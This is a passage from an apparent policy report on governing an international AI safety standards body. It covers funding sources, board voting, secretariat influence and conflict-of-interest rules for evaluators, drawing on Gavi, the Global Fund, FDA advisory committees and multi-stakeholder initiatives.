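Compulsory fees are more secure than voluntary ones. A broker that stops paying FINRA loses most of its business, and a registrar needs its contract with ICANN, so neither can easily withhold money in protest. But FINRA and ICANN each collect from thousands of companies, whereas the strictest tier of the EU's code was expected, when it was drafted, to cover only 5 to 15. Suppose ten developers fund a budget of $100 million, and the largest pays $40 million. If that company fails or leaves the market, the other nine must pay two thirds more on average, or the body must cut its spending by 40 per cent.

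ICANN's registrars vote on their own fees, and approval depends partly on how much the registrars in favour have paid. AI developers should not have a similar vote, because there are so few of them that a developer that paid a large enough share could reject the budget by itself. A fee formula fixed in law would avoid this, but the body would then depend on the countries that passed the law, and the United States could end most of the body's income by repealing the law.

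Voluntary gifts are the quickest to arrange, because a foundation or company can decide without waiting for a parliament. They are also the easiest to withdraw, and a dominant donor is hard to replace. Klabbers reports that in Gavi's first ten years, its only private donor besides the Gates Foundation was the La Caixa Foundation, which is linked to a Spanish bank. In 2011 Britain and the Gates Foundation set aside about $110 million to match gifts from other private donors until 2015. Companies liked the offer because it made their contributions look larger next to those of governments. Private donors other than the Gates Foundation still provide only a small share of Gavi's money.

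A pledge is also less useful than cash. According to Klabbers, UNICEF's financial rules prevent it from signing long-term purchase contracts unless the money is already in its account. A standards body with similar rules could not sign five-year contracts with evaluators until it had received the money, even if a reliable donor had pledged it.

The safest arrangement would probably combine fees that governments require developers to pay, a limit on any one company's share, and state contributions paid several years in advance. Nguyen and colleagues would not use industry money to define what is safe, so state contributions could fund that work. Foundation gifts could cover starting costs and travel for members from poorer countries, because losing a donor would do less damage in those areas. The body would also need a reserve. In the $100 million budget example, $80 million would replace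 the largest developer's payments for two years, long enough to find other money or cut spending gradually.

### How far the health funds are a guide

The health funds have the most experience seating governments, foundations and companies on one board, and an AI body could learn a lot from how they define constituencies and handle donors. Their voting rules are a less reliable guide, because blocking a decision has different consequences in a health fund than in an AI body.

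When the Global Fund's board cannot agree on a grant, no money goes out. Recipients do not get their medicines and donors do not get the results they are paying for, so both groups have a reason to settle. Developers, however, can go on releasing models under the existing rules if a standards board is deadlocked, so a company that blocks a strict standard may get what it wanted. A rule that lets a minority block decisions can therefore encourage compromise in a health fund but could stop a standards body from acting at all.

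Money is also easier to divide than a safety limit. If two countries each ask for $50 million and a fund has $80 million, it can give them $40 million each. But suppose independent experts think a model is too dangerous if it raises novices' success rate in a cyberattack test by 20 percentage points, and the companies want a limit of 40. A compromise at 30 would allow some models the experts consider too dangerous.

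Supporters of the comparison can answer that mixed boards can take decisions some of their members would rather avoid, since health funds have imposed costs on their own board members. Gavi bargained for lower prices for rotavirus and five-in-one childhood vaccines while vaccine makers sat on its board, and the makers did not leave.

This is a good answer, but it depends on two features of Gavi. Vaccine makers had only two of the 27 votes, so they could not have blocked the tougher bargaining. They also got longer contracts and early payment in return. At CEPI, where large companies needed the funding less, the board weakened its policy on access to vaccines.

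The leading AI developers are in a stronger position than the companies that wanted Gavi's orders, and a standards body would have no orders to place with them. Governments could offer other incentives, such as accepting one set of tests in several countries, as medicines regulators do, or buying AI services only from developers that had passed. Hassabis told Axios that being tested would bring prestige because it would show that a laboratory mattered (reported by TechCentral). Prestige may attract a new company, but it gives an established one little reason to hold back a profitable model.

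Gavi's example is therefore most useful for rules that place little burden on developers or affect them all in much the same way, such as common test methods and incident reports. Developers may even want these rules if their competitors have to follow them. The example is much less useful for a rule that would keep one company's model off the market while its rivals continued to sell theirs.

A standards body could adapt one of the Global Fund's voting procedures, in which a motion to refuse money passes without a formal vote unless enough members of both groups object. An AI board could similarly let a safety standard drafted by independent experts take effect after 30 days unless 11 of the 20 members voted against it. The companies and foundations, with eight votes between them, would need three more to stop it. Governments might hesitate to give a panel of experts so much power, but each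 could still decide whether the standard became law in its own country.

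## Secretariats and conflict-of-interest rules compared

If a safety standard takes effect unless 11 of 20 board members object, whoever drafts it has more influence than most board members. In an AI standards body, the secretariat would organise much of the drafting, so conflict-of-interest rules that covered only the board would miss some of the most influential people.

### How staff shape a board's choices

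Secretariat staff can influence a decision through the options they present. Suppose the board has to set the limit for the cyberattack test, and its members usually settle on the middle option. If staff offer limits of 10, 20 and 30 percentage points, the board will probably choose 20. If they offer 20, 30 and 40, it will probably choose 30.

Members may find the influence of a secretariat's staff hard to undo. Staff proposals give governments a starting point for negotiation, according to *Making International Institutions Work* (Lall 2023). When governments disagree, that starting point may prevent a bargain that another would have allowed. Staff who prepare the budget and the board's work programme also influence which subjects get money and time.

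The secretariat also gains influence by drawing up the shortlist of experts. A drafting committee of former AI company engineers might choose a different practice network than a committee of academic security researchers would, and that choice could decide whether a model passes.

The greatest advantage of an AI body's staff would probably be their access to confidential information. Unlike the medicines regulators at the ICH, many governments on an AI board would have no confidential company data of their own. If staff reported that a model had passed comfortably, a member from a country without a safety institute would have little basis to disagree.

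### What makes an international staff effective

Lall's research supports giving staff considerable freedom from governments. *Beyond Institutional Design*, an earlier article by Lall, compares the World Food Programme (WFP) with the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO). Both had almost universal membership, a mandate to promote food security and about 4,000 staff. Yet in British and Australian government ratings of 50 organisations, the WFP had the eighth-highest average and the FAO the fifth-lowest.

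Lall mainly blames governments for poor performance, whereas a common explanation is that officials pursue bigger budgets or become too attached to their own procedures. Governments agree on a common purpose when they found an organisation, but later try to use it for national ends. Formal guarantees of independence offer little protection, because no higher authority reliably enforces them against powerful states.

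The 2017 article combined five governments' evaluations of 53 organisations with a survey of their officials. The book covers 54 organisations and also compares similar ones in detail, including WHO, Gavi and the Global Fund. According to *Making International Institutions Work* (2024), a review that shares the book's title, the case studies link better performance to the freedom staff have in practice, not to their freedom under the rules. Lall attributes this practical freedom to partnerships with outside organisations, which can supply money, expertise and political support, and to work that governments find hard to monitor.

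The evidence depends partly on the views of interested parties, because officials reported on their own freedom and donor governments judged performance. Lall accepts that cause and effect may also run both ways, because a successful organisation attracts partners who then help to protect it. The reviewer points out that organisations with similar freedom can perform very differently, perhaps because some staffs are more ambitious or use their freedom better.

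The theory is even harder to apply to an AI body because Lall assumes that companies and other non-state groups usually lack formal seats and can influence policy only indirectly. Developers on an AI board would have votes, and they might also provide much of the outside money and expertise that helped staff resist governments. A secretariat could therefore become more independent of the US government by relying more on companies such as Google.

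Staff with this much freedom would need other checks. According to the review, Lall argues that transparency, evaluation, investigation and outside participation can replace some of the control that governments give up. An AI secretariat could publish the options it rejected and why. It would also need an inspector cleared to read secret test results, because publishing its reasons would not expose mistakes in those results.

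### Hosted, independent or borrowed staff

The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park in 2023 have faced a smaller version of the same design problem, because each host country has largely organised its own meeting. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways to provide more continuity. Its 30 authors included Lall and two Google DeepMind employees.

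With light coordination, the host does most of the work with a small team. This is cheap and flexible, but records and experience can be lost when the next host takes over. A formal secretariat has permanent staff and its own resources, so it can track promises and build expertise, but it takes longer to negotiate and costs more. Velasco and colleagues recommend a hybrid, with a small core team that stays from one summit to the next and a second team that each host appoints.

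Their memo draws practical advice from existing organisations and a workshop with past summit organisers, but does not test which format works best. Its recommendation suits meetings that produce declarations. A standards body that handled unreleased models would need a larger permanent staff, and with regular rotation, more people would leave with confidential knowledge.

Velasco and colleagues call a secretariat independent if no single government, company or institution has exclusive control over it. An AI body should use a stricter definition. A secretariat funded entirely by three developers could meet this one, since none of them would control it alone.

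The main options for staffing a standards body's secretariat are an existing organisation's staff, an independent staff, and secondees, who work for the body temporarily while remaining employees of a company.

| | Hosted by an existing organisation | Independent | Company secondees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Quick, because the host already has offices, contracts and legal status | Slow, because the founders must arrange these | Quick, because the companies already employ the experts |
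| Main advantage | Low starting costs | Continuity and its own expertise | Current knowledge of frontier models |
| Who can put pressure on staff | The host and its members | The board and the main funders | The employers they will return to |
| Main danger | The host's priorities or membership may put others off | High cost, and staff who are hard to oversee | Drafts that favour an employer, or leaks about its rivals |

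A host's membership can matter as much as its competence. Velasco and colleagues warn that a secretariat at the OECD might struggle to win trust because China is not a member. A host or partner may also want to do some of the new body's work itself. Klabbers reports that when Gavi and UNICEF began negotiating harder over vaccine prices, they took time to agree on their roles, partly because UNICEF could see itself as the natural leader. Gavi was no longer on UNICEF's payroll by then, which probably made it easier for Gavi to develop its own role.

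The UN's experience with borrowed staff suggests that secondees can damage trust even when they do useful work. In the 1990s, its peacekeeping department used military officers lent free of charge, mostly by rich countries. Developing countries objected to the influence this gave the lenders, and in 1997 the General Assembly decided to phase out the arrangement. Secondees from AI companies could cause a similar dispute, because the developers with the most engineers to spare would have the most people in the secretariat.

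Nguyen and colleagues suggest that it would be safer to have company engineers build shared testing tools. For example, the engineers could maintain the practice network for the cyberattack test, while permanent staff set the pass mark and handle results from competing developers.

### Disclosure can make advice worse

Permanent staff can have conflicts too, and the simplest rule is to make them declare their interests. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Cain, Loewenstein and Moore tested how disclosure affects advice. Volunteers estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could examine the jar closely suggested a figure to them. The volunteers and some advisers earned more when the volunteers' estimates were accurate, while other advisers earned more when the estimates were too high.

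On average, advisers suggested about $16 when they had no conflict, about $20 when they had a hidden one, and about $24 when the volunteers knew about it. The volunteers discounted the advice after a warning, but not by enough to make up for the extra exaggeration. The advisers may have exaggerated more because they expected the discount, or because they felt the warning made it fair to do so.

A one-off game with coins leaves out a professional's reputation and the risk of losing a job. Disclosure can also help if it comes early enough. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so when they would otherwise have to disclose it. An AI body should therefore ask for declarations before it appoints anyone, while candidates can still sell their shares or turn down the job, rather than at the start of a meeting.

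### Recusal and the votes on new drugs

Some of the best evidence on recusal comes from the committees of outside experts that advise the FDA on new drugs. Lurie and colleagues (2006) studied 221 of these committees' meetings from 2001 to 2004. At least one member or voting consultant disclosed a conflict at 73 per cent of the meetings, but only about 1 per cent of committee members stepped aside. Excluding the conflicted members' votes would have reduced support for the drug at most meetings but would not have changed which side had a majority.

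Pham-Kanter (2014) examined about 15 years of votes and found that experts with financial ties only to the company seeking approval were more likely to support its drug, especially if they had served on its advisory board. Experts with ties to both the company and its competitors showed no similar tendency.

These ties may not have caused the votes, since companies may hire experts who already like their products. Counting votes also misses the influence of a conflicted expert who persuades colleagues and then abstains. Gavi allows some of this influence by letting conflicted members make a statement. Still, the findings suggest that an AI body should worry most about people with a tie to one developer, especially when they review that developer's models. Recusal is practical in those reviews, unlike in votes on general standards, because other experts can take over.

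### Selling shares and waiting to change jobs

A ban on holding shares removes a financial interest, so it doesn't have to be managed at every meeting. The FDA bars many of its employees from owning shares in the companies it regulates. US federal officials who have to sell shares can often defer the tax on their gains by reinvesting in approved assets, such as diversified funds. Employees of an international body would need a similar deferral from their own governments, or some would face a large tax bill when they took the job.

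There is little direct evidence on whether such bans improve decisions. They do not address friendships or the hope of returning to an old employer, and they may put off good candidates. Former AI company staff may find it especially hard to comply if their shares are not publicly traded, because the company may restrict when and to whom they can sell.

Cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between a regulator and a company, are meant to keep the hope of a future job from influencing decisions. In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found that credit-rating analysts gave companies they later joined more favourable ratings than other agencies did. But deHaan and colleagues (2015) found that SEC lawyers who later joined private law firms had, on average, pursued their cases more aggressively.

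The type of future employer may explain the difference. An analyst could please a future employer with a generous rating, while an SEC lawyer could impress a law firm by being tough and skilful. An AI body could therefore make evaluators wait before joining a developer whose models they had reviewed, but let them move straight to a university or another public institute.

Evaluators would need pay while they waited. If ten left each year and each received $100,000 for a six-month wait, this would cost $1 million a year. That would be modest for a body that could afford to test frontier models, but large for a small secretariat. Nguyen and colleagues also want to make evaluation a lasting career. They propose conflict rules that discourage people from using the job mainly as a route into a frontier company, and scholarships in return for public service.

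### Separating committees and excluding companies

Gavi keeps vaccine makers off the committee that makes commercially sensitive decisions. The best test of this kind of separation comes from banking. In 2002 and 2003, American regulators made investment banks separate the analysts who recommended shares more strictly from the colleagues who sold services to the same companies. Kadan and colleagues (2009) found that afterwards, analysts whose banks had business ties to a company were no more likely than others to recommend its shares, but were still reluctant to give negative recommendations. They also found that recommendations in general became less informative.

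Separation therefore reduced one bias, but some knowledge may have been lost. If an AI body kept developers off the committee that sets pass marks, it could limit that loss by asking the developers to explain their models in writing or at recorded hearings.

WHO goes further in its Framework of Engagement with Non-State Actors, which its member states adopted in 2016. Companies may provide evidence and take part in consultations, but WHO must protect its standard-setting from undue influence. It does not accept company secondees, and it refuses to work with the tobacco and arms industries. Separate rules apply to foundations, universities and NGOs, but WHO must treat any of these organisations as part of the private sector if a company has enough influence over it.

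That last rule would be useful for foundations whose wealth comes mainly from one AI developer, but its effect would depend on how strictly officials apply it. In January 2017, WHO gave the Gates Foundation a formal status that lets it attend WHO governing body meetings without a vote, despite health campaigners' objections that the foundation's endowment held investments linked to food and drinks companies. The case shows that people can disagree about what counts as independence even under a detailed policy, though it is not evidence that the investments influenced WHO.

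WHO's ban on tobacco companies would be a poor model for frontier AI. WHO can write advice on smoking without the companies' help, but AI testers need access to developers' models. WHO's rules for other companies fit better, because they would let developers supply evidence without helping to make the final decision.

### What a review of 40 mixed initiatives found

Most evidence on these tools concerns one rule at a time, but *Not Fit-for-Purpose* (2020), by the human rights research group MSI Integrity, covers whole organisations. It reviews 40 international initiatives that set standards for companies, and sometimes governments, on subjects such as palm oil, clothing factories and online privacy. The group's researchers spent a decade interviewing hundreds of people, observing meetings and analysing more than 1,500 pages of procedures.

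Among the initiatives that disclosed who sat on their main decision-making body, 98 per cent included both companies and civil society. Only 13 per cent included people from the groups the standards were meant to protect, such as farm workers. MSI Integrity found that civil society groups often lacked the time and money to take part as equals. They usually needed company support for major reforms, so companies could resist change without controlling the whole board.

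MSI Integrity considered monitoring and enforcement weak. Most initiatives did not require unannounced inspections, and only 11 of the 18 that could discipline members published a list of those they had suspended or expelled. In the previous five years, only five of the 20 oldest initiatives had directly measured their effects on the people they were supposed to protect. MSI Integrity concluded that such initiatives could help people build trust and learn from each other, but that governments should not rely on them to protect human rights.

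Several of the initiatives and their supporters objected. Bennett Freeman, who had helped to found or govern four of them, argued in the Harvard Law School Human Rights Clinic's *Time to Bury MSIs?* that the 40 initiatives were too varied for such broad conclusions. He added that they were meant to fill gaps left by governments, never to replace governments. The Fair Labor Association's *Statement on the Not Fit-For-Purpose report* makes the same point about its own work. ETI's *Multi-Stakeholder Initiatives, report response* (2020) welcomes the review but questions applying a single label to such different organisations.

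ISEAL's *Response to MSI Integrity report* points to a public collection of more than 700 studies on the effects of sustainability standards and similar schemes. ISEAL, an association of standards organisations, says the evidence shows benefits for small farmers and tree cover, among other things, but accepts that standards can do less about complex problems such as human rights abuses.

The critics are right that the review says little about what would have happened without these initiatives. Abuses may continue in an industry even if a standard has reduced them. *The New Regulators* (2018), an earlier report by MSI Integrity and the Duke Human Rights Center, also warns that their database records whether an initiative has a certain feature, not whether the feature works. The database would therefore count a complaints procedure even if nobody followed it.

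Outsiders have had trouble filling this gap, partly because some initiatives were reluctant to publish assessments of their work. Before a consultation in 2013, MSI Integrity asked five of them for permission to release updated drafts of its pilot evaluations. Two agreed and one did not reply. The Fair Labor Association and the Global Network Initiative, which Freeman helped found, declined. The founders of an AI body could require regular outside evaluations and allow the board to withhold only security secrets from publication.

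The review's findings on enforcement are the most relevant to frontier AI. Reserving seats for civil society would achieve little if developers could delay every sanction, or if nobody outside the secretariat could tell whether a developer had followed the standard.

### An evaluator with shares in a rival

Suppose an evaluator left developer A a year ago and still owns $2 million of its shares. The secretariat wants her to lead a review of an unreleased model from developer B. If the model fails and A's shares rise by 2 per cent as a result, she gains $40,000. She may be honest, but her shares could still influence close judgements, such as whether to count a novice's partly successful cyberattack as a success.

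If she only discloses the shares, she still makes those judgements. The board would not know how far to discount her findings, and B could use the declaration to attack a correct result.

A reviewer who owns shares in developer A could recuse herself from the review of its competitor B, but A also competes with developer C, so she would have the same conflict there. She could not review A either, because a lenient result might raise the value of her shares. A consistent recusal rule would therefore keep her out of almost every frontier review.

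A 12-month cooling-off period would not help, because she has already served it and still owns the shares. Spreading the $2 million equally across A, B and C would give her less reason to favour one of them, but she would still gain from lenient rules for the whole industry.

Selling the shares would remove the financial conflict. If A allowed sales only twice a year, she could promise to give charity any gains made before she could sell. If the shares rose from $2 million to $2.6 million, she would give away $600,000. But she would still lose money if they fell, which would give her a reason to protect A. If A allowed it, she could remove both incentives by agreeing now to sell later at a fixed price.

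The secretariat would have to settle this before she saw B's files. If she discovered B's model was far ahead of A's, she could sell her shares before the market found out. She would still have that information if she recused herself afterwards. Nguyen and colleagues note that companies now grant testers access at their own discretion, one release at a time and under non-disclosure agreements. B might refuse access if it thought a rival's shareholder would see its model.

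Secrecy would also make any bias harder to detect. If the findings revealed how to carry out a serious cyberattack, the body could not publish them for other researchers to check. A second team with security clearance and no shares in any developer could repeat some of the tests without seeing the first team's conclusions.

The body would need enough people without shares to do this. Suppose it has 12 qualified evaluators, eight of whom own shares in developers, and carries out 20 reviews a year. If each review takes three people 20 working days each, the reviews require 1,200 days of work a year. The four evaluators without shares, working 220 days each, can provide only 880. If two of the others sold their shares, the six could provide 1,320 days, enough for the reviews and a little repeat testing.

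The body should therefore help new staff sell their shares instead of rejecting everyone who owns them. Until her sale goes through, the evaluator from developer A could work on the practice network while colleagues check that her changes do not favour A's models.
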